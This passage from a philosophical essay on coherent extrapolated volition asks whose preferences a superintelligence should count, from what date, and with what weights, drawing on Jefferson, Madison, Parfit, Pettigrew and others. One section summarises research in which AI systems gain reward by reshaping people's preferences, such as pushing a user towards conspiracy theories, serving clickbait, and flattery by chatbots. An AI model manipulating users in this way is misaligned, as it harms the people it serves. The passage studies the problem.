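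To work out how long a decision could bind people, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could take on debts for 34 years, at 22 for 33 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he looked for the point at which most of the adults alive when a decision was made would be dead. He took a table of 23,994 deaths by age, published by the French naturalist Buffon, and imagined a society in which that many people were born each year and died at those ages. It would always contain 617,703 people, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

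Jefferson concluded that no nation could validly contract a debt lasting more than 19 years. In his example, if Louis XIV and Louis XV had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled the whole income from French land, their successors would not have to hand France over to the Genoese. He applied the same limit to legislation: "Every constitution then, and every law, naturally expires at the end of 19 years." He considered enforcing one for longer an act of force.

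Jefferson anticipated the objection that the living are already free because they can repeal old laws. He replied that repeal would be equivalent to expiry only if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. In practice, representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal faces various checks. He concluded that a law that expires is easier to control than one that needs repeal.

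Jefferson's term is the same whatever the size of the original majority. At the rates in the example of 100 voters, replacement would reverse a majority of 52 to 48 in under three years, but would take more than 19 years to reverse one of 65 to 35. The term depends on how long people live. If a superintelligence ended ageing, most of the adults alive when it first read preferences might never die, and by Jefferson's reasoning their decisions would never expire.

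### Madison's reply

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790) that Jefferson's idea was a great one, but he doubted that it could work. He argued that a government that had to be remade every 19 years would lose the respect that people give to old institutions. The revisions could also create factions that would not otherwise exist, and if the public failed to act in time, there might be no government at all.

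He also thought that debts could fairly pass from one generation to the next. The living have a natural claim only to the earth as nature left it, and they owe something for the improvements the dead have made. A debt that pays for defence against conquest benefits people not yet born, and 19 years may be too short to repay it. His test was whether the burdens left to the living exceeded the benefits they had received.

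For ordinary laws, his objections were practical. Most property rights depend on legislation, so they would disappear unless legislators renewed the laws in time, and violent struggles would follow between those who wanted to restore the rights and those who wanted to change them. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached. The obstacles that Jefferson blamed for preventing the repeal of bad laws could also prevent the renewal of good ones.

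Madison saw no alternative to tacit assent, the idea that people accept established laws if they do not openly dissent. Without it, he argued, even majority rule would fail, because the rule that a majority binds everyone rests on an earlier agreement that in strict theory needs every member's assent. People who came of age later never gave theirs, so society would need either to get their express consent to majority rule or to pass every law again unanimously whenever someone joined. Even so, he would have liked Jefferson's principle that the earth belongs to the living to discourage each generation from placing unjust burdens on its successors.

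Tacit assent is more convincing when people could change something by dissenting, so silence would mean little under a superintelligence that nobody could stop. The AI could estimate whether newcomers would object on reflection, but acting on that estimate would mean giving their preferences weight, which a single fixed reading doesn't allow.

### Expiry and entrenchment

Jefferson's proposal resembles a modern sunset clause, under which a law lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Entrenchment instead makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law. In the example of 100 voters, a five-year sunset clause would end option X, because only 48.5 voters would then support renewing it. If removing X required a two-thirds majority, X would last about 27 years at the same rates, and most voters would oppose it for roughly 24 of them.

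CEV's power to rewrite itself is more like a power to repeal a law than a sunset clause, and CEV's first result could remove that power. Yudkowsky expected CEV's successor to include a bill of rights, and suggested that it might bind every later system for ever, "even if we change our minds later". He thought people might rather destroy themselves than let their descendants permit some horrors. The protection could be valuable, but the people alive when preferences were first read would choose which rights it covered.

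A sunset clause for a superintelligence would avoid this, provided the designer could say what happens when its authority lapses. Shutting the AI down would also end any protection people had come to rely on, much like the gap between governments that worried Madison. Keeping it running until people agreed on a replacement would let the original result continue, perhaps indefinitely.

### A veto for the past

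Programmers might want to look at the predicted outcome of CEV before irrevocably starting it. They might also appoint what Yudkowsky calls a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would inspect the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This led him to ask whether the past should have a veto over the future.

Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had gone. Others would be horrified that federal law had forced every state to accept what they saw as a few white people's opinion that black people were people. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. He concludes that something about the future is certain to horrify us too, however well things go.

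The comparison is a good reason not to treat present disgust as proof that an outcome is bad. It is a weaker argument for reading preferences at a later date, because most readers already think the later society in the example was better. People in a society that had become crueller, or whose rulers had spent a century shaping its opinions, would find their ancestors' objections just as quaint. An early date protects against such decline but also excludes improvement, and a designer who has to choose in advance doesn't know which to expect.

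Unlike an election in 1800, a CEV reading that year would have counted enslaved people equally with their owners, and women equally with men. It would also have been based on what they would all want on reflection, whereas the visitors in Yudkowsky's example react with the beliefs they already have. Yudkowsky left open whether a safe design needs a Last Judge. A Last Judge's veto could stop a disaster, but it would also let one person's unreflective opinions at one date override everyone's idealised preferences.

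### Manipulating the date

Announcing a future reading gives people time to change the result. Suppose the 100 voters learn that a single permanent reading will take place in three years. Without interference, Y would win by 50.1 to 49.9, so one additional supporter would be enough for X. If the base includes children, as CEV's does, X's supporters could have more of them. They could also shape other people's opinions, or pay for medical care to keep their own side alive. A ruthless group could kill its opponents. Y's supporters could do the same things, and both sides would be competing for control of everything that followed.

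Reading preferences repeatedly lowers the stakes of each reading, because the winner controls only one term, but the contest starts again each time. Under continuous updating, groups have no single day to prepare for. An extra supporter is useful at any time, and a majority keeps its advantage only while it remains a majority, unless it uses its power to end the updating.

Fixing the date in advance stops people from moving it to suit themselves. In the example, supporters of X would want the reading as soon as possible and supporters of Y would want a delay. Designers who could start whenever they liked might watch the forecasts and wait for a favourable day. But people could still change the population before a fixed date. Drawing the date at random from a long period would make a brief effort to do this less worthwhile, though a lasting increase in supporters would still help whatever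 the date.

If the date has already passed, nobody can add or remove members of the base. But the designer still has to choose which past date to use. Five years into the example, the designer could make X win by choosing the start, or Y by choosing the end of the third year. Trying several dates and keeping the one with the best result would be what Yudkowsky calls gerrymandering. People could also destroy or forge evidence of what members wanted, especially those who had since died. And anyone who expected the designer to choose a past date could manipulate the population before that date.

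An earlier date leaves out more living people. A designer could reduce this problem by using the moment of the public announcement, which would include almost everyone alive and give outsiders no time to prepare. People who knew about the announcement beforehand, probably including the designers, would still have time to prepare.

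## Choosing among a person's changing preferences

After settling the base and the reading date, the designer must still choose which of a person's preferences to count, because preferences change over a lifetime. A forty-year-old may want things that they would have rejected at twenty and will reject again at sixty. The simplest option is to extrapolate from what each person wants on the reading date, but the designer could also count what people used to want, what they will probably come to want, or some combination.

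One formula covers all of these possibilities:

V(x) = Σᵢ Σₜ w(i,t) × u(i,t,x)

Here x is a plan, i is a member of the base, and t is a time in that person's life, such as a year. The term u(i,t,x) measures how strongly person i would favour plan x after reflection that starts from their outlook at time t, and w(i,t) sets how much that preference counts. The designer adds up the weighted preferences for every person (Σᵢ) and every time (Σₜ), then selects the plan with the highest total, V(x). This requires a common scale for one person's earlier and later preferences as well as for different people's.

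| View | Weight w(i,t) |
|---|---|
| Present preferences only | 1 on the reading date, 0 at all other times |
| Past and present | 1 for each year up to the reading date, 0 afterwards |
| Present and expected future | 0 before the reading date, 1 for each year from then on |
| Whole life, equal per year | 1 for every year of life |
| Whole life, equal per person | 1 ÷ the number of years the person lives |
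| Discounting | Smaller the further a year is from the reading date |

Weighting every year of life equally gives more influence to people who live longer. Suppose sixty people favour plan X throughout lives of 50 years, and forty people favour plan Y equally strongly throughout lives of 90 years. Y wins by 3,600 to 3,000 if every year counts equally, but X wins by 60 to 40 if each person has the same total weight. Rich people tend to live longer than poor people, so counting by years would favour the rich. If future years also count equally, a plan can gain weight by lengthening its supporters' lives. Counting by persons has an odd result too, since each year of a life that ended at five would count 18 times as much as each year of a life that ended at ninety.

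### Desires a person no longer has

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls some desires conditional on their own persistence. For example, someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to do so only if they still feel like it then. Nobody has a reason to fulfil such a desire once it has gone.

Other desires carry no such condition. Parfit imagines that for fifty years his two strongest desires are to see Venice saved and to be one of its saviours, and he pays regularly into a preservation fund. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring about the city. If stronger and longer-lasting desires count for more, and he has only a few years left to live, his old desires may outweigh everything he wants now or will want later. A theory that treats all times alike would then imply that he is irrational to stop paying.

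This conclusion could be avoided if he has changed his mind about what is worth wanting, since Parfit agrees that a person can usually ignore a desire that depended on a value judgement they now reject. But many desires fade without any such change. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if his desires later changed. He still thinks poetry just as worthwhile, but he no longer has any wish to write it. Most people would find it hard to believe that he now has a strong reason to try.

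The appeal to a change of mind also applies to future preferences. Parfit takes an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values sex, spontaneity and risk but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If he thinks those later values worthless, Parfit argues, it would be irrational for him to give them the same weight as his present values. Supposing that people grow wiser with age doesn't help, because if the young man could predict a particular later opinion and believed it would be better justified, he would in effect already hold it. Judgement can also get worse, as when poets make poorer and poorer selections of their own work.

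Parfit feels the force of the objection that it is arrogant to assume one's present values are the right ones, but he points out that it proves more than a defender of self-interest wants. If a person should doubt that their present self knows best, they should also doubt that they know better than other people. The argument would then lead them to give equal weight to the values of everyone as likely to be right as they are.

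A procedure like CEV already treats people equally, but it favours the present over other times if it counts only present preferences. Following Parfit, we can ask why it should matter when someone has a preference if it doesn't matter who has it. One answer is that people alive now must live with the result and could object to it, whereas their earlier selves could not. This is a reasonable ground for ignoring past preferences, but it also supports counting expected future preferences alongside present ones, because people's later selves will have to live with the result too.

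### Getting what one wants at the time

According to Chris Heathwood's *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006), the philosopher Richard Brandt defended a theory in 1979 on which a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, but by 1982 he had concluded that no such theory could deal satisfactorily with changing desires. Suppose someone has always wanted rock and roll at their fiftieth birthday party, but a week beforehand comes to prefer easy listening. If past desires count, they should get rock and roll, which seems wrong. But counting only present desires also goes wrong. Someone who wants pushpin, a simple children's game, today but will want poetry for the rest of their life is not better off with a permanent supply of pushpin.

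Some philosophers hope to solve the problem by counting only what people would want if they were fully informed, and CEV rests on the same hope. Heathwood is sceptical. He calls ideal desires the "deus ex machina" of this literature, and thinks a fully informed person could coherently change what they want for its own sake. The young man in Nagel's example might know everything about both ways of life and still move from one to the other.

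Heathwood replies to Brandt by counting a desire as satisfied only if the person gets the thing while they want it. This gives the right answer in both cases. The guest of honour gets easy listening, and the lover of pushpin gets poetry, because one day's disappointment matters little compared with decades of getting what they want. In the formula, u(i,t,x) would then measure only how far the plan gives person i at time t what they want at that time.

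But Heathwood admits that it is unclear how this applies to desires about other times. That is a serious limitation for CEV, since many of the relevant wishes concern the distant future. Someone who wants living oceans in 500 years will probably not be around to want them then. Heathwood prefers a theory that avoids this difficulty, on which wellbeing consists in believing that one is getting what one wants. He proposes it as an account of wellbeing, not as a rule for a powerful AI. If it were used as one, it would reward the AI for convincing people that the oceans were safe, whether or not they were.

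### Choices that change the chooser

Matching a plan to people's future preferences is harder when the plan changes those preferences. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Krister Bykvist (2006) considers a person who would prefer to be single if they married and would prefer to be married if they stayed single, so neither choice would match their later preference.

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that incoherence threatens if preferences determine what is better for us and desires determine what is good for us. Suppose a person would rate married life at 4 and single life at 6 if they were married, but married life at 3 and single life at −2 if they were single. If they marry, their preference makes single life better for them than married life. But they would like married life if they led it and dislike single life if they led that, so married life would be good for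 them and single life bad. The bad life would then be better for them than the good one.

Bykvist concludes that what a person would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to what they prudentially ought to do. This leaves the 4 for married life and the −2 for single life, so the person should marry. The principle gives a clear answer, but it favours any option that makes people like what they get. A plan that lowered everybody's expectations could score better than one that met them. *Hidden Desires* describes a related objection to desire theories, called the problem of prudential neutrality. Such theories seem to make a person indifferent between fulfilling an existing desire and replacing it with an equally strong one that gets fulfilled. Most people think that existing desires should come first.

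### Weighing past and future selves

Richard Pettigrew (2018), in a draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, makes this priority a matter of degree. He treats a person as a group of their selves at different times and takes a weighted average of those selves' values. In one of his examples, Aneri must choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She now values police work at 3 and conservation work at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and rate police work at 10. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same.

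Suppose Aneri ignores her past selves, gives her present self a weight of α and gives her future self the rest, 1 − α. The value of joining the police is then 3α + 10(1 − α), or 10 − 7α, and the value of conservation work is 5. She should join the police if α is less than 5/7, or about 71%, and choose conservation if α is greater. As Bykvist recommends, the calculation leaves out what Aneri would think, as a police officer, of the conservation job she never took.

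Pettigrew considers an objection, which he credits to Hild, that the recommendation may change with the amount of detail in the description. If someone's values may shift as they learn more, becoming a parent could come out better than staying childless, but worse once they distinguish between having an introverted and an extroverted child. He answers that the description should include everything that any of the person's past, present or future selves cares about, after which further detail makes no difference. Doing this for a whole population would require an enormous amount of detail.

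Pettigrew also thinks the preferences of past selves sometimes deserve weight. In his example, Blandine spent years wanting to be a musician, and gave up time with her friends to practise and to study so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and became devoted to particle physics. She would not have won her university place without the studying. Pettigrew argues that a self who has justly benefited from certain kinds of sacrifice by earlier selves owes their preferences some weight. He compares Blandine to a young woman whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her, and who can reasonably consider her grandmother's wishes when deciding whether to go to university.

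A libertarian would object that people owe nothing for benefits they never asked for. In Robert Nozick's example, a person who throws books into other people's houses cannot then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that people have some obligations they never agreed to, such as helping a drowning child. He also compares a person's successive selves to a group whose members take turns making all the decisions. Whoever is deciding ought to consider the others' preferences because the others have no power to decide.

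The principle might also encourage people to do favours to gain a hold over someone. Pettigrew answers that such a favour would be an investment rather than a sacrifice, so it would create no obligation. A designer who applied the principle to billions of people would therefore need to know what each of them had given up and why.

Aneri can choose her own weights, but a designer has to set them for everybody. The designer could ask what weights each person would choose after reflection, but someone would still have to decide at what age to ask, because Aneri might favour her present self at twenty and her later selves at sixty.

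### Preferences shaped by a lack of options

How a preference arose may matter as much as when someone held it. Jon Elster made adaptive preferences a prominent topic in *Sour Grapes* (1983), whose title refers to the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster distinguished the fox's change of desire, which is not deliberate, from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have.

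The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting hardship, such as landless labourers and subjugated housewives, often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wishing for more. Measuring wellbeing by satisfaction would therefore understate their deprivation. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in rural India who lacked a reliable supply of clean water but had apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation as unjust. The case for discounting such adaptive preferences is that the people who did most to limit someone's options should not benefit because that person has stopped complaining.

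In the formula, a designer could respond by lowering the weight w of adaptive preferences or correcting their content u. Suppose 60 of 100 people favour plan X, which leaves a village's water supply as it is, and 40 favour plan Y, which improves it at some cost. Thirty of X's supporters have never had clean water and have stopped wanting it. If the designer gives these thirty people's preferences zero weight, Y wins by 40 to 30. If the designer instead uses the preferences they would have after experiencing clean water, and twelve of them would switch to Y, Y wins by 52 to 48.

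Both methods can be called paternalistic, but ignoring people's preferences is much harder to defend. It would give some of the poorest people less say because they are poor. Correcting the content of their preferences keeps their weight equal, and the other eighteen still count as supporters of X. However, the designer has to predict how clean water would change their wishes and may attribute the designer's own values to them. Information alone may not undo adaptation either, because a person can know exactly what others have and still feel that it is not for people like them.

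Adaptation is also often sensible. Most people who give up hope of becoming concert pianists and learn to enjoy other work are better off for it. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal of the preference should distinguish the good ones from the bad. This is less paternalistic than letting outsiders decide, but someone thoroughly resigned to their situation may endorse their resignation too. Fairness would also require the designer to examine preferences adapted to having too many options, such as those of a rich person who can't imagine life without servants.

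### Persuasion and upbringing

Parents and teachers instil children's first values, often deliberately, before the children can assess them. A group that spends the month before the reading date persuading people to favour plan Y is also trying to change what they want. A designer who counts preferences that came from upbringing needs a reason to treat those that came from the campaign differently.

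Dishonesty would be one difference between a campaign to change people's preferences and an ordinary upbringing, but extrapolation is supposed to correct false beliefs anyway, and the campaign might be truthful. Motive is a less reliable guide. Parents usually aim to prepare a child for life while campaigners aim to change the result of the count, but some parents raise children to be loyal supporters of a cause, and some campaigners sincerely want to inform people. How long people have had to reconsider seems more important. An adult has had years to meet other opinions and abandon what their parents taught them, whereas someone who changed their mind last week has not. Extrapolation could supply the missing reflection, but a campaign that changed people's basic values might also change what they would conclude on reflection.

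The designer could ask people whether they approve of how others influenced them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for government nudges, under which a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects consider it legitimate. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a concern that L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised about this test. If a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because of that change. If the designer instead asks people beforehand, they might refuse an education that they would later have good reason to value.

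It can also be hard to tell from the outside whether a change is an improvement. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that, over repeated sessions, two groups of participants came to use fewer features of the cases in their moral judgements. If they had stopped considering all the information, an AI should perhaps ignore the change, but if they had worked out which features mattered, it would be better to follow the later judgements.

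Averaging preferences over a long period would protect the result against a last-minute campaign. In the earlier example, eleven people who switched to Y overturned X's lead of 60 to 40. If a campaign caused that switch in the final month, but the designer averaged the monthly figures for the last ten years, support for X would still be 59.9%. This is a practical reason to count past preferences even if Parfit owes nothing to Venice. But an honest change of mind that late would have just as little effect. For Y to win, the same eleven people would have to switch more than nine years before the reading date.

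### AI systems that change what people want

Political campaigners have to persuade people before the reading date, but an AI that acts on people's preferences can keep influencing them afterwards, and may have an incentive to. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI repeatedly chooses an action, the action affects the next state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores each step. They then let the person's outlook change too, partly in response to the AI's actions. Each outlook has its own reward function, so the same action can score well by one and badly by another.

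In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first exposure scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each exposure scores +100. If the AI maximises the total score, judging each exposure by Bob's preferences at the time, it will always convert him when it plans at least three steps ahead. Never showing him the theories is best by his original preferences and always showing them is best by his new ones, so no course of action is best by both.

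Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that an AI could follow in such cases.

| Objective | Preferences used to judge the AI's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | The AI may lock them in, or make the person miserable later |
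| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot aim to improve on them, and may still influence people badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter their natural course | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those at the present step, ignoring all later steps | The AI may still manipulate people for immediate gain, and is less capable |
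| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set, and the AI may still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often the only permissible course is to do nothing |

An AI that follows people's initial preferences can still have an incentive to influence them. If Bob were a conspiracy theorist at the start, the AI would keep him one, and would convert him again if he ever recovered. Following initial preferences can also lead the AI to change a person. The researchers adapt Parfit's poet into a man called Derek, who longs to write poetry but would hate it if he did. An AI that followed his original ambition would push him into writing poetry and keep him at it, although he would then score every further step at −10.

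Shortening the AI's planning horizon does not solve the problem either. Some manipulation is worthwhile only over a long period, but other kinds increase the AI's reward immediately. Clickbait attracts readers today and loses their trust later, so an AI that looked only one step ahead would choose it. Carroll and colleagues connect these results to chatbots, whose standard training relies on people's ratings of answers they have already read. This resembles the final reward objective and may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

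The researchers' own objective, ParetoUD, allows the AI to act only if its policy is at least as good as doing nothing under every outlook the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that can't be improved under one outlook without becoming worse under another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. The researchers think the model could easily extend to the combined preferences of a group. If the AI instead had to satisfy every possible outlook of each of eight billion people, almost any plan would fail.

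In "AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions", Carroll et al. list coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as an example of privileged reward, an objective in which the designer picks the preferences the AI should satisfy. They see nothing wrong with this objective if the chosen preferences lead to good results, but they think it is hard to choose well in complex settings. An AI that measured people's idealised preferences once and followed the result would at least gain nothing by altering their later preferences to make them easier to satisfy. It would have an incentive to do so if it measured them repeatedly and its success depended on satisfying the preferences it found each time.

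The eight objectives fail in small invented examples, which show that such failures are possible but not how common they would be. The model also assumes that the AI knows exactly how people's preferences would change. Carroll and colleagues reply that this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty would remain even with perfect knowledge. They also found that the same numbers could describe influence that seemed welcome. For instance, few people would object if the AI introduced Bob to music that he disliked at first and then came to love. The mathematics therefore cannot determine which influences are legitimate.

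*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only standard, a system that respects people's agency looks the same as one that has shaped what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a whole population rather than a single user, and examines how the strength of an AI's alignment interacts with changing circumstances, how people are connected and how they differ. It also cites Kanwal and Tran (2026), who argue that alignment should mean regulating how AI systems influence the development of human preferences. Anyone regulating that influence would have to decide which changes are acceptable before setting any weights.

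## Whether idealisation makes numbers and dates irrelevant

The choice of members, date and weights would hardly matter if reflection always led people to the same conclusion. Suppose everyone who knew enough and thought for long enough would come to favour plan Y. A base of 100 people would then choose Y, as would a base of eight billion. A reading in 1800 would give the same result as one in 2100, and neither a baby boom nor a last-minute campaign could change it.

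Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect a good deal of agreement among idealised preferences, but he thought it "quite unlikely" that everyone would arrive at a single grand theory of morality. He also accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, in which case he thought the AI should report failure rather than force an answer.

### Why idealised preferences might agree

Some disagreements would disappear if people had the facts or found better solutions to their problems. Others come from impulses that people would rather not have, such as hatred of another person, or from decisions they would not want anyone to count as part of their volition. Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to reduce all these disagreements.

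He also thought that goodwill has an advantage over hatred. Hostile groups' wishes cancel out because they want opposite things, as Catholics and Protestants did in Belfast, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both wished everyone well. If 45 people want group A to prosper and group B to suffer, 45 want the reverse, and ten want both groups to prosper, we can count each wish for a group to prosper as +1 and each wish for it to suffer as −1. Both groups then score 45 − 45 + 10 = 10, so the ten well-wishers get their way.

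But the hatreds cancel only because the two sides are the same size. With 60 people on A's side and 30 on B's, A scores 40 and B scores −20, so the AI would act on the larger group's hatred. So this reason for expecting agreement depends on the size of each group, unless reflection removes the hatred.

Extrapolation can also make people's preferences diverge. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for the range of plausible outcomes of a person's extrapolation, and he admits that including someone's wish to be a better person can increase it. Someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to become may leave millions of later decisions open. Two well-informed people may still disagree about how much freedom to give up for security, because neither is making a mistake that more information would correct.

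### What the ancient Greeks should have done

The Arbital account tests proposals by asking what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had been the first to build a superintelligence. They would need to avoid making their own values permanent, without knowing which of those values later people would reject. They couldn't tell the machine to do what is right, because it needs a question it can compute. Asking it to predict what people would think in a thousand years wouldn't work either, because its own actions would influence those people. If it did nothing, they might by then have tried to modify their own brains and accidentally left themselves in a state of empty bliss.

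Under CEV, a change of moral opinion counts as progress if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. A Greek slaveholder might come to oppose slavery after learning what it was like for the enslaved and hearing the arguments against it. Merely adopting a conqueror's customs would not count as progress.

The Greeks could pass this test without reaching the same endpoint as people today. Their idealised selves might give up slavery and glorious death in battle, yet still want a society with more honour and less privacy than our idealised selves would want. That society might be a good place to live, but the reading date would still have changed the result. Comparing the Greek result with modern opinion wouldn't show whether the date matters, because our idealised preferences may differ from what we think now. If a procedure turned every Greek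 into a typical liberal of 2026, the most likely explanation might be that its designers had built in their own views.

Societies may also acquire moral commitments partly by chance. Suppose a popular novel makes one generation care about the suffering of fish, and no later generation gives up that concern. Extrapolating from the preferences people held before the novel might never produce it. People in each generation could then be content with an extrapolation from their own time but appalled by one from a century earlier.

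The metaethical view behind CEV allows for this, because it ties what is right to the idealised self of whoever is asking. An ancient Greek and a modern person could therefore disagree about what is right and each be correct in their own sense of the word. According to the Arbital account, it is unlikely that every human has the same moral questions in mind.

It nevertheless compares CEV to the way scientists settle disputes. Two researchers who disagree about the mass of an electron might agree to let a machine work it out by sound scientific reasoning. The comparison helps explain why people might accept a procedure before anyone knows its result. But an electron has the same mass whoever measures it, so good measurements should agree. It is much less clear that there is a single answer on which people's idealised preferences would converge.

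### Agreement that depends on who took part

Even complete agreement would not make numbers irrelevant. In *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model in which people repeatedly average one another's opinions:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion after t rounds, expressed as a number, and aᵢⱼ is person j's influence on person i. The influences on each person add up to 1.

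Let 0 stand for full support for plan X and 1 for full support for plan Y. Sixty people start at 0, forty start at 1, and everyone has equal influence. In the first round, everyone moves to the average, 0.40. If the population includes another thirty people who start at 1, then 70 of the 130 start at 1, and everyone settles at about 0.54. If the AI adopts whichever plan is nearer, it adopts X in the smaller population and Y in the larger one, even though everyone within each population agrees.

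The consensus also depends on the date. If eleven of the original 100 people switch from 0 to 1 between spring and autumn, the consensus moves from 0.40 to 0.51. When influence is unequal, people usually take longer to agree, and those with more influence over the whole group pull the consensus further towards their starting opinions.

CEV models people as having "grown up farther together". If a group in that model is persuasive partly because it is large, its size affects the result before the AI combines any preferences. An aggregation rule that ignored numbers could not undo this effect, because everyone would already hold the same opinion.

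A designer could try to make people respond to positions regardless of how many others hold them. If supporters of X and supporters of Y each had half the total influence, the consensus would be 0.50 whether there were 100 or 130 people. But the result would then depend on what counted as a separate position. If the thirty newcomers supported Y for religious reasons and the designer treated theirs as a third position with a third of the influence, the consensus would rise to 0.67. Yudkowsky's own proposal leaves the matter to the people being extrapolated, who may judge that some kinds of social influence are not worth modelling and so might exclude conformity.

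The people in DeGroot's model learn only what others think, so the model represents reflection poorly. Suppose instead that after each round of averaging, everyone also moves a tenth of the way towards 0.7 because the best arguments support that answer.

| Rounds of reflection | Average opinion, 100 people | Average opinion, 130 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
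| 50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both populations now reach the same endpoint, which is the condition that would make numbers and dates irrelevant. It is much stronger than agreement within one population. From the fourth round onwards both populations favour Y, though only narrowly in the smaller one, so the choice of plan stops depending on the newcomers long before opinions match exactly.

How long the designer lets reflection continue therefore matters. Stopping after two rounds would leave the smaller population in favour of X. However, the further an extrapolation goes, the less well people today may understand its result. Yudkowsky wanted much stronger evidence before an AI acted on a distant volition, and would have let people's moderately extrapolated selves decide whether to go that far. Those selves might still disagree in ways that reflect how many people started on each side.

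### Doubts about a single endpoint

The example with 0.7 assumes that reflection leads to a single answer. Philosophers have questioned this even for one person, in debates about full-information accounts of wellbeing, which define what is good for a person as what they would want for themselves if they were fully informed.

David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could have the required knowledge from a single point of view. Some lives can be understood only by living them, and living one can change what another would feel like. In his example, someone who has already experienced many of the options society offers can't discover first-hand what it is like to be an Amish person who doesn't know about them. If the idealised person tried out lives one after another, the order might affect which they preferred. They could instead forget each life before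 starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but there is no obvious reason to trust the reaction of someone who suddenly recovers so many memories.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) adds that what people can appreciate depends on their personality. A timid person and a reckless one might learn the same facts about mountaineering and respond differently. To appreciate every possible life, a person would have to take on incompatible traits. Even if someone could become fully informed, they might change so much that their original self would have little reason to accept the informed self's advice.

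Sobel also objects that a perfected self might find its original life so inferior that it would recommend death. A reader commenting on the Arbital account replies that the idealised self should have only knowledge and skills that the original person could acquire with enough time and resources. It would then see the original person as misinformed rather than hopeless, and would know how to improve things. This restriction is sensible and may also help with Rosati's worry, but the order in which a person acquires the knowledge could still affect what they come to want.

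In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a version of the problem that applies directly to CEV. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. In the example, he considers himself an altruist and learns that the novel would convert him too. If his idealisation includes reading it, he becomes an egoist who thinks the book showed him the truth; otherwise, he remains an altruist who thinks it brainwashes people. On the view he is examining, his values just are whatever the correct idealisation produces, so there is no further fact about what he really values that could decide between the two outcomes.

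Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the correct idealisation and finds problems with all of them. Applying one rule to everyone regardless of their attitudes, such as giving them full information, would still leave people to settle conflicts between their own desires. A rule based on each person's present attitudes would be unclear if they were undecided about how to reflect, and would mean they could not be wrong about it. Using the method that people would choose once idealised is circular, and almost any process could pass that test, since a successful brainwashing would also leave its victim grateful for it.

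Yudkowsky answers the circularity by proceeding in stages. An AI would ask what someone would count as wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then ask that slightly wiser self the same question, and so on until the answer stopped changing. This avoids the circle, but if the process can settle on more than one answer, the one a person reaches depends on where they start. The reading date would then matter a great deal, because it determines which books they have already read and which arguments they heard first.

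Carlsmith also thinks people may agree on a good deal even if idealisation has no single endpoint. It seems unlikely that many of his possible idealised selves would want to fill the universe with helium. Yudkowsky likewise wanted the AI to work out a range of possible results, and to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He also suspected that it might be easier to predict what a whole planet's population would want than what any one person would want.

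So numbers and dates may make little difference to whether disasters that nearly every idealised person would oppose are rejected, but may still influence which of many tolerable futures people get. Agreement on rejecting disasters is valuable, and it might be enough for an AI limited to what Yudkowsky called emergency first aid. It would not justify letting the AI choose among tolerable futures as if all reflection led to the same one.

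### Idealising before or after combining

CEV extrapolates each person's preferences and then looks for agreement among the results. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, argues for the opposite order. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbours similarly, but if each could redesign the universe, each would create a world the others would find hellish. The post argues that preferences cohere less the further they are extrapolated, so an AI should combine them while they are still similar and then extrapolate the result.

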